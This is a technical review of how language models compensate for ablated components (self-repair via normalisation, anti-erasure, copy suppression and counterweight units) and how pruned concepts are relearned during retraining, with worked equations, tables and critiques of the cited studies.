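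The search ranked the connections between components by their estimated influence on this measure. To test a set of connections, the researchers ran the model on the second prompt and replaced those connections' values with the ones from the first. A score of 1 means the model's preference moved all the way to its preference on the first prompt, and 0 means it did not move. The main circuits scored between 0.86 and 0.92 in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

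After deleting each main circuit, the researchers searched the remaining connections and found nothing that scored above 0.0005. When they deleted only the 20 strongest connections, the best remaining set still scored below 0.06. If a second complete circuit for animacy had been active alongside the first, this procedure should have found it.

It could easily have missed a dormant backup, for three reasons:

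- As the paper describes the test, the pasted values come from the intact model. A dormant backup contributes almost nothing there, so pasting in its output would change almost nothing. Its response to the loss of the main circuit is never recorded.
- The deleted connections are not silent during the test. They still carry their values from the second prompt, which favour an inanimate noun. A backup that responds to a missing signal might not respond to a contrary one.
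- The deletion may also have cut off the backup's input. The connection from the input text to the first MLP layer was among the most important in the main circuit, and a backup for a later step would probably need the same information about the verb.

In the indirect-object task, for example, Wang and colleagues saw the backup name movers because they removed only the name movers and left the earlier heads in place. If they had also removed the S-inhibition heads, the backups would probably have lost the signal that steers them to the correct name.

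A separate test in the animacy study gives more direct evidence of weak compensation. The researchers ran the full model on the first prompt but gave the 20 strongest connections their values from the second. The score fell below 0.06 in all four models, while swapping other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left it at 0.58 or more. But if some of the top 20 carry the identity of the verb, swapping them is much like changing the verb in the prompt, and a model shouldn't fully compensate for that because it needs the verb.

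The positive and negative results suggest that compensation is common for components near the output that promote an answer, and less common for components that supply the information the answer depends on. This pattern is only plausible so far, because measurements based on direct effects favour late components and no study here ran the same test on components at every stage of a circuit.

### Newer models and larger sizes

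*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair in newer models, namely Gemma-2 2B and two sizes each of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, none larger than 3 billion parameters. It ablated several attention scores at once, which determine how strongly a head attends from one token to another, and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each score alone.

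Ahmad and colleagues asked four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters and from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons had a surprisingly large influence on the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the opposite statement cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%. Later components were free to respond, so this drop is what remained after any compensation. Swapping in these values is harsher than removing the neurons, because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer.

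Ahmad and colleagues then tracked 81 later units whose weights connect them to words for truth or falsity. The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the strength of the signal from the important neurons, and 52 of these changed in the compensating direction. The response therefore exists in four recent model families, on a task unrelated to copying names. Because they chose the units for their connection to those words, the counts don't measure how common compensating units are in the whole model.

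A third line of work measures changes inside the residual stream instead of changes in the prediction. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the stream during ordinary forward passes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In five of seven model families the average was about −0.2, so on average each layer partly undid what the previous one wrote. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern.

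Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's contribution up or down in Llama 3.1 8B before passing it to the next layer, which is a more direct test of compensation than observing cancellation in an intact model. The next layer's opposition increased nearly linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer began to write in the same direction as the missing signal, most strongly in the earlier layers. They caution that this is an abnormal state for the model and that other forms of self-repair could be responsible. Cosine similarity also gives only the direction of the response, so the experiment does not show how much of the contribution the next layer restored.

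Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured the amount. Let $v$ be what the previous layer wrote, $\hat v$ the same vector scaled to length 1, $x$ the input to the next MLP and $m(x)$ its output. They defined damping as

$$D = \frac{\langle \hat v,\; m(x-v) - m(x)\rangle}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The angle brackets give the component of the difference along $v$. If $D$ is 0.3, the next MLP writes back 30% of the previous layer's contribution when that contribution is removed. A value of 0 means the MLP makes up for none of the loss along $v$.

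Pythia-160M had a damping of 0.36 and OLMo-1B, a small open model, 0.30. OLMo-1B had almost none early in training, so its response developed as it learned. GPT-2 also had some damping, although its neighbouring layers don't cancel overall because each layer also adds to what the previous one wrote. A model can therefore have this response without visible cancellation.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also found less cancellation than Patrawala and colleagues had reported. Using the earlier study's released method on its main model, they obtained an average of −0.12 over the layers where the effect was supposed to occur. They dispute the earlier study's proposal, which it did not test, that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's measurements, an MLP damped the previous layer's output from a different token at least as much as its output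 from the current token. This suggests that the MLP damps whatever input it receives, rather than specifically correcting the previous layer's mistakes.

The response was missing from some models. Damping was absent in OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, and in two modified versions of Llama-2-7B. It was also absent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest model in the study. The main experiments on compensation stop at smaller sizes:

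| Study | What the researchers removed or replaced | Largest model | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Whole attention or MLP layers | Chinchilla, 7B | Logit of the top prediction on factual prompts |
| Rushing and Nanda | Single heads | Llama, 7B | Logit of the next token in ordinary text |
| Gong and colleagues | Groups of heads | Llama 3.1, 8B | Continuation of repeated random tokens |
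| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two neurons | Gemma 2, 9B | True or false verdicts |
| Dam and Gopalakrishnan | The previous layer's output, as input to the next MLP | gpt-oss, 20B | Replacement within the residual stream |

None of these studies measured how much compensation changes the predictions of models with more than 9 billion parameters, and none tested models with tens to hundreds of billions. They also do not show whether compensation gets stronger or weaker as models get larger, because they removed different parts, used different text and measured the response in different ways.

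Architecture may matter as much as size. Both gpt-oss-20b and the smaller OLMoE are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. OLMoE had a damping of 0.12, the lowest among the ten models with gated MLPs in the main comparison. Two models are too few for a general rule, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran gpt-oss-20b with its weights stored at low precision. Still, results from ordinary 7-billion-parameter models may not hold for large mixture-of-experts models.

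## What causes compensation when the weights are fixed

Most language models are trained without ablations, so their ability to compensate for them needs an explanation. Researchers have proposed several, and more than one can apply to the same model. The simplest is that removing a component changes the divisor in the final normalisation step, which rescales everything that remains. This does not require any later head or neuron to respond.

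### Normalisation

Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's norm. If an ablation reduces the norm, $S$ falls and every remaining contribution to the logits grows.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Pythia runs the attention and MLP parts of each layer side by side, so no other component comes after such a head. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $L$ the unembedding row of the correct token and $\Delta H$ the change in the head's output. Ablation changes the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, and the logit from $\langle r, L\rangle / S$ to $\langle r + \Delta H, L\rangle / S'$. The difference between the two logits is

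$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where the direct effect uses the original divisor. Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ from both sides gives the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}).$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor makes up for 38% of the loss because it acts on the whole remaining logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

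When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components are probably promoting it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output therefore tends to shorten the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

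This kind of compensation restores no lost information. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor makes the model more confident but can't change which token ranks highest. It also widens the gap between two logits, so measuring a margin instead of a single logit doesn't remove the effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They warn that this figure is evidence that the effect exists, not a precise measurement. Because the raw ratios were so extreme, they used only the top 2% of tokens and capped each ratio between 0 and 100%. With that cap, the average could be 30% if normalisation more than replaced the head on 30% of the tokens and did nothing on the others. They sometimes describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored half of a head's direct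 effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the repair.

Normalisation seems to matter less on the indirect-object task. Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the margin, and normalisation supplied only about 0.14 logits of that. Normalisation never contributed more than 0.21 logits, however many heads they removed, and beyond about 140 heads it made the damage slightly worse.

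### Erasure and anti-erasure

The rest of the compensation has to come from changes in what later components write. These components may raise the correct token's logit more or lower it less.

Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of reduced opposition. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a total of $0.3x$. Ablating the early component removes what the later one responds to, so both contributions disappear and the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the direct effect of the ablated component was $x$. The self-repair is $-0.3x - (-x) = 0.7x$, even though no component has started adding to the logit.

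Erasure is when a later component cancels an earlier component's contribution, and anti-erasure is the loss of that cancellation when the earlier component is ablated. Anti-erasure requires the later component to depend causally on the earlier one. If something further upstream drives both instead, ablating the earlier component leaves the later one's negative contribution in place, and the logit falls by the full $x$. Finding two components with opposite contributions in the intact model is therefore not enough to predict repair.

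McGrath and colleagues saw erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to individual neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and picked the tokens on which that layer compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so measurements of the whole layer would not have revealed the erasure.

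A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But picking the largest of thousands of changes after the fact will always turn up some large ones. Rushing and Nanda also found that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed a little, and these changes mostly cancelled out.

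The neurons that compensate vary with the text. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. In Llama-7B, typically only the top compensating neuron was an erasure neuron in the intact model. Anti-erasure therefore explains part of how MLP layers respond, and the rest is less clear.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood erasing component is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers from the indirect-object circuit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that this attention head mainly stops the model from repeating words on ordinary text.

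Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", early layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues checked both steps in the head's weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token drew the head's attention to that token more strongly than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except these two steps, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

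Copy suppression leads directly to anti-erasure, because ablating the heads that predict a name leaves the suppressing head with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and added up the changes in direct contribution across the later attention heads. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total. This figure comes from one task in one small model, and it excludes the response of the MLP layers and the normalisation step.

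The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other. When the earlier head lowers a token's logit, the later head receives a weaker prediction of that token and suppresses it less. Ablating the earlier head makes the later one suppress the token more, so compensation here preserves the suppression.

One would expect suppression to develop after copying, because it acts on what has been copied. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found this order in three Pythia models as they learned the indirect-object task. For a period early in training, Pythia-160M favored the wrong, repeated name and chose correctly only 32% of the time. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive.

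| Training step of Pythia-160M | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Head's direct contribution to that name |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 85% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93% | −6.22 |

To test whether the missing suppression caused the errors, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final margins in the 160M model, 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

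These results support the idea that suppressing heads form because they improve ordinary predictions, and that repair is a side effect. The link is indirect, though, because the heads in this study suppress a wrong name, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small suppress the correct one. Dahiya and Blondin also don't know why copying develops first, since the order could depend on the training data.

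### The dropout explanation

Another possible cause is dropout. It disables random parts of the network during training, so training favors backups that can compensate for a missing part.

But dropout is not necessary for compensation, which also appears in models trained without it. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and without randomly skipping whole layers. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in them. Dropout could still make compensation stronger, and training the same model with and without it would test this.

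### Iterative inference

After the name movers are ablated, some backup heads not only stop opposing the answer but also add to the correct name's logit. One explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines a provisional prediction in the residual stream.

On this view, many heads can do the same task. An earlier component writes a signal that a name needs to be copied, and the first capable head copies the name and marks the task as done. If a researcher ablates that head, the task isn't marked as done, so a later head copies the name.

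Rushing and Nanda offer several pieces of evidence for this:

- The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small also copy names on some ordinary text, with nothing ablated, so this ability is not reserved for emergencies.
- When the backup heads receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, they start copying names. Both groups of heads seem to respond to the same cue.
- Some heads do less when their own output is already in the stream. For one such head in GPT-2 Medium, the researchers added its output to its input at one, three and five times its normal strength, and its direct effect fell further each time.

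But other heads did more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The hypothesis also fits poorly with heads that seem to have no backup, such as induction heads. It doesn't easily explain Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that an MLP layer damps input from another token as much as input from the current one.

McDougall and colleagues looked for the "done" signal in GPT-2 Small's weights and found that the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to the name that was copied. Removing the name movers would therefore let the backups attend more to that name, as the hypothesis predicts. Most backup heads barely changed when the researchers removed only the part of the output that raises the name's logit, so the signal is more than the prediction of the name.

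Gupta and colleagues tested more directly whether a signal in the output of the primary, name-copying heads controls the backup heads in the Pythia models. If it does, removing that output from a backup head's input alone should be enough to activate the backup. They removed the name-copying heads' output from the inputs of selected backup heads and left it available to the rest of the network. The backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. It rose only when the researchers ablated the name-copying heads for the whole network.

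So these backup heads were not simply responding to a signal from the primary heads that the task was already done. A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which another component relays that signal, is still possible. By contrast, the suppressing heads opposed the correct name less as soon as the name-copying heads' output was removed from their own input.

### Counterweights and the dose of an ablation

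Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation works like anti-erasure. In their account, later units always respond to an important signal in the same way, and many of them counteract it. Ablation weakens the signal, so these units counteract it less.

An ordinary ablation can't test this well because it compares only two states, with the component present and with it removed. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal in steps. In their true-or-false task, each statement had a partner that differed in one fact and had the opposite answer. In each of the four models, they adjusted the one or two "core" neurons that carry about half of the verdict.

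Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. The researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it takes the value from the partner.

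At each dose, they measured a later unit's contribution to the verdict by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement when the core neurons there are set to the matching opposite dose. The contribution $E$ is the resulting fall in the correct verdict's margin, so it is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Unlike direct logit attribution, $E$ includes effects that pass through later layers.

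Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The intercept, $\text{own}$, is the part of the unit's contribution that comes from sources other than the core neurons. The slope $\gamma$ describes how the unit responds to the core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

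Suppose a unit has $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, and at −1 it contributes 4, so it now supports the correct verdict. The same rule, $\text{own} + \gamma \times \text{dose}$, gives all three values, and the sign changes only because the dose does.

The researchers tested 81 later units, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted each line to a unit's contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the unit's contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation (R²) at these new doses, depending on the model.

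Units whose input weights aligned more closely with a core neuron's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed the same kind of response, so instruction training did not create it.

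Normalisation explains little of this response. A change in the divisor multiplies a unit's contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn opposition into support. Ahmad and colleagues calculate from the measured changes in the divisor that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30% estimate, which came from removing whole heads and measuring the effect on the final logit. Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons to values those neurons take on similar statements, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, and measured the effect on individual units.

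The law comes from only one task and one position in the prompt, where the model gives its verdict. The researchers claim it only for $|\lambda| \le 1$, because the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. They also chose units because they were connected to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units.

A separate test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small gave a similar result. Seven of the ten circuit heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup heads do not switch on when the name movers are ablated.

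### Do backups switch on, or does opposition lapse?

A backup that worked like a switch would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level. The straight lines are evidence against this in the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Because the researchers used only five doses in the range, they can't rule out another smooth curve, and they don't claim to. The seven GPT-2 heads that followed the law on the indirect-object task also responded gradually.

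But a unit can respond gradually without having opposed the answer in the intact model, where it contributes $\text{own} + \gamma$. If $\text{own}$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is −3, the unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 3 when the signal is gone. Most people would call this a dormant backup, yet its negative slope makes it a counterweight. If $\text{own}$ is 4 and $\gamma$ is still −3, the unit is also a counterweight, even though it contributes 1 in the intact model and so already supports the answer.

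The result for the seven GPT-2 heads therefore shows that they support the correct name more as the signal weakens. It doesn't show that they opposed it beforehand. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads had no large negative effect on the margin in the intact model and began adding to it after the ablation. The two sides' disagreement about these heads is partly over words, since both can accept that the response was built into the weights before the ablation and that some heads contribute more afterward.

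The evidence for real opposition is better in the true-or-false task. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one neuron lowered the correct verdict's margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 at the strongest dose. That dose is well outside the range where the law holds, but the opposition in the intact model doesn't depend on the law.

The freezing test that Gong and colleagues used shows whether a candidate's response helps the margin, but not how. A suppressing head that opposes the answer less would get the same positive result as a head that starts to promote the answer.

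Gupta and colleagues come closest to separating the two. In six Pythia models, they removed name-copying heads worth about 0.8 logits of the margin, then divided the compensation between reduced opposition from each model's two main copy-suppressing heads and the net change in all other heads and MLP layers.

| Pythia model | Direct loss | Reduced suppression | Other heads and MLPs | Normalisation | Remaining loss |
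|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

A negative number in the last column means that the model did better after the ablation. In the 410M model, most of the compensation came from weaker suppression. In the 1B and 1.4B models, nearly all of it came from other components. Because the source differed even among models from the same family, trained on the same data in the same order, a single mechanism is unlikely to explain compensation everywhere.

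The column for other heads and MLPs includes both backups that switched on and any neuron or unlisted head that only opposed the name less. An experiment could separate the two by applying doses to these components and recording whether each one supports or opposes the answer in the intact model.

The table also gives some of the best evidence on how compensation varies with model size. On this task, the three smaller models made up for the entire loss, while the three larger ones made up for less than half. One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to lose. The suppressing heads lower the margin by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and by only 0.2 in the intact 12B model.

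Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models favour the correct name too strongly in their middle layers and then correct for it. In the four smaller models, the correct name's margin over the wrong name does peak before the final layer. But the peak disappears when the researchers compare the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead, so the explanation is still tentative.

The total change can also understate how much the heads respond. In the 12B model, the other attention heads added a net of only 0.07 logits, but the loss grew by 0.30 when the researchers froze the 34 heads that had responded most helpfully. Helpful and harmful changes may be cancelling each other out.

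### Choosing an ablation

The choice of ablation affects how much self-repair an experiment finds. Zero ablation tends to change the length of the residual stream the most, so it can inflate the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation. Zero-ablating one Pythia-160M head with no other component after it sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor removes a real part of the model's response, so reporting results with and without the fixed divisor is most informative.

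The dose formula reveals a further problem, which is that the same ablation can have a different strength on every prompt. Solving it for $\lambda$ gives the dose of any replacement value $v$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The table applies this to an invented neuron whose average activation over the whole dataset is 2.

| Activation on the statement | Activation on its partner | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
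|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In the first row, zero ablation sets the neuron to the value it has for the opposite answer. In the second row, it changes nothing because the neuron was already at zero. In the third row, the two activations are close together and far from zero, so zero ablation changes the activation by much more than it normally varies. Mean ablation removes the signal exactly in the first two rows, reverses it in the third, and leaves it unchanged in the fourth. An average over such prompts therefore combines the effects of several different interventions.

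Resampling has the same problem, because the dose depends on which other input the replacement comes from. Averaging over many replacements reduces the noise but doesn't show how large the dose is.

If a task has matched pairs of prompts, a researcher can avoid this by choosing the doses directly and keeping them between −1 and 1. Testing several doses also shows whether the response is gradual. Prompts from ordinary text have no natural opposites, so for them it is better to use mean ablation or resampling with many replacements, and to check how much the divisor changed.

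To find what causes the compensation, researchers also need to freeze the possible sources both separately and together. In Pythia-410M, the ablation in the earlier table slightly increased the margin. When the main backup heads were frozen, the ablation reduced the margin by only 0.08 logits. When the suppressing heads were frozen as well, it reduced the margin by 0.73, close to the full direct loss of 0.80. The 0.08 drop alone could suggest that the model barely needed the ablated heads.

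## How retraining moves a removed function to other neurons

Compensation with fixed weights ends when the researcher undoes the ablation, but what the network learns through retraining remains. A network with two components is enough to show both processes and how they differ.

### Both processes in one small network

The input is $x = 1$. Component A writes $a = 1$. Component B reads both A's output and the input, and writes $-0.4a + vx$, where $v$ is a weight that starts at 0.2. The output of the network is the sum of the two:

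$$y = a + (-0.4a + vx) = 0.6a + v.$$

With A intact, the output is 0.8. Ablating A sets $a$ to zero, and the output falls to 0.2. A's direct effect was 1.0, but the output drops by only 0.6, so the self-repair is 0.4. All of it comes from B, a counterweight that stops subtracting 0.4 when A is ablated.

Now keep A at zero and train $v$ to bring the output back to 0.8. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(y - 0.8)^2$ and a step size of 0.5, each step changes $v$ to

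$$v - 0.5\,(v - 0.8),$$

which halves the remaining error. The last column below gives the output if someone restores A at that point.

| Training steps | $v$ | Output with A at zero | Output with A restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 1.325 |
| Many | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

After retraining, the ablated network has the same output as the original, 0.8. B's fixed response replaced 0.4 of the 1.0 that A used to contribute, and training replaced the other 0.6. B still contributes that extra 0.6 when A is present, so restoring A raises the output to 1.4.

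B's weight of −0.4 would not have changed even if the researcher had trained it too, because its training signal is proportional to $a$, which is zero throughout. But many training recipes also shrink every weight a little at each step, whether or not it receives a signal. The −0.4 would then slowly move towards zero, and restoring A would push the output up towards 1.8.

### Putting the component back

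The last column of the table suggests a test for real models, which is to put the original component back after retraining and compare the output with that of the original model. If the output overshoots, other parts of the model have learned to do the component's job. If the model had only compensated with its existing weights, the output would match the original model's.

The test requires measuring the output with and without the component, both before and after training. In the toy network, the output before training is 0.8 with the component and 0.2 without it. After training, it is 1.4 with the component and 0.8 without it. The test also needs a control model that trains for just as long with nothing removed. In the toy network, the control would not change, since its error is already zero.

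The result is harder to interpret in real models. Training may have changed the layers before the component, so the restored component receives different input than it did in the original model. Pasting in its output from the original model avoids this. A probability near 1 has little room to overshoot, so logits are a better measure. An overshoot is also more informative than its absence, because B could have learned to write an extra 0.6 only when A is missing. Restoring A would then return the output to exactly 0.8, even though training had moved the function.

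The test also requires the component to stay off during training. Suppose the researcher sets A's weight to zero once and then lets it train along with $v$. If A writes $ux$, with $u$ starting at zero, the output is $0.6u + v$ and both weights grow. Training settles at about $u = 0.26$ and $v = 0.64$. The output is again 0.8, so someone who looked only at the output would not notice that A has regrown to about a quarter of its old strength.

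### Pruning the neurons for a concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this process in language models, reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They used DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT with 66 million parameters, as well as DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They trained each model for three epochs (passes through the training data) on named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They then removed the neurons most closely tied to place names and trained the model on the same task again.

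To choose the neurons to prune, they compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words. They ranked all the neurons in the model by the size of this difference and divided the ranking into groups of 100. A neuron's saliency is the position of its group, scaled so that the top group gets 1. They pruned the most salient half of the neurons by setting their weights to zero.

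A neuron here seems to be one entry of the vector that a layer passes on, rather than a neuron inside an MLP. Neuron 4,148 of DistilBERT is in layer 5, which is consistent with 768 entries per layer. Pruning half of these entries is a very large intervention. The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters but reports results for 12 layers and the input embeddings, which matches the smallest GPT-2.

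The table shows the F1 score for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of names the model marks that are correct with the share of real names it finds.

| Stage | DistilBERT, salient half pruned | DistilGPT2, salient half pruned | DistilGPT2, random half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
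| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained nearly all of it after two epochs of retraining. Lo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they instead pruned the neurons for people's names. F1 on those names fell from 0.965 to 0.020, then recovered to 0.947 after two epochs.

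This shows that half of DistilBERT's neurons are enough for the task after a little training. It is weaker evidence about the concept of a place. In a run that scored places separately, F1 fell by about 95% for place names and 97% for names of all types, so the pruning disabled the whole task. The retraining data contained thousands of correctly labeled place names. A model that had never represented places could have learned them from that data, though perhaps not so quickly.

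### Where the concept went

To find the neurons that had taken over, Lo and colleagues then counted the salient neurons, those with a saliency above 0.5, in each layer. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the most, with 22% of the salient neurons. After eight epochs of retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the most, with 20%. The share in DistilGPT2's last layer fell from 26% to 8%. They concluded that the concept had moved to earlier layers.

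Saliency is a poor measure for this purpose because it is only a rank. Half of the neurons always have a saliency above 0.5, however well the model represents places. If the pruned neurons stay inactive, they drop to the bottom of the ranking and the remaining neurons fill the top half. The remaining neurons are mostly in the earlier layers, since pruning removed roughly three quarters of DistilBERT's last layer but only about a third of layer 2. Some of the shift to earlier layers would therefore appear even if retraining had moved nothing. The ranking after pruning but before retraining would be a better baseline.

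The other two models give the claim little support. In GPT-2, the last layer's share of the salient neurons grew the most, from under 1% to 11%. For DistilGPT2, the paper reports that the last layer holds 26% of the salient neurons before targeted pruning but only 7% before random pruning, although both figures describe the fine-tuned model with nothing removed. The before and after columns may be swapped in one of the tables. Until someone explains the difference, we can't tell from the DistilGPT2 results which way the concept moved.

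A second measure, similarity, compares what a neuron responds to before pruning and after retraining. Lo and colleagues took the five words that accounted for most of the neuron's activation at each stage, converted them to word vectors and averaged each set. Similarity is the cosine between the two averages, and they counted any value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

The researchers warn that the relationship between saliency and similarity is not clear. In DistilBERT, neurons that scored high on saliency after retraining also tended to score high on similarity. The researchers suggest that these neurons were primed, meaning that they already responded to something close to place names and needed only a small change. This is plausible, since training changes weights in proportion to the signal that passes through them. But in DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 whether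 or not they had become salient for place names. And when the researchers pruned people's names from DistilBERT, the average similarity was 0.93 in the lowest layer, 0.21 in layer 4 and 0.04 in layer 6, although the concept was most salient in layers 4 to 6 after retraining.

Some neurons came to respond to a mixture of old and new concepts. Neuron 4,148 at first responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic", so two of the original words had returned alongside new ones. Cases like this are suggestive, but five words don't describe much of what a neuron does, and "Egyptian" was close to a place name from the start. Lo and colleagues presented the mixing as demonstrated in the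 preprint's abstract, but in the published abstract they write only that their findings suggest it.

They also pruned the neurons for the narrower concepts of the United States, Mexico and Canada to see whether the broader concept of North America would return. It returned only weakly, with most layers ending at an average saliency between 0.45 and 0.65.

### Did the pruned neurons stay off?

All of this depends on whether the pruned neurons' weights could become nonzero again during retraining. The paper describes setting these weights to zero before retraining, but it does not describe a mask that resets them to zero after each training step.

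Its other details conflict on whether pruned neurons can become active again. Of the neurons that have taken up the concept, the pseudocode measures similarity only for those that were pruned, which makes sense only if they can. But a caption for the retrained model describes the pruned neurons as inactive, and the layer counts are supposed to exclude them.

Without a mask, retraining can restore a removed neuron if some of its incoming or outgoing weights survived, as it did with A in the version of the toy network where $u$ could train. Some of the recovery might then come from the old neurons resuming their original function.

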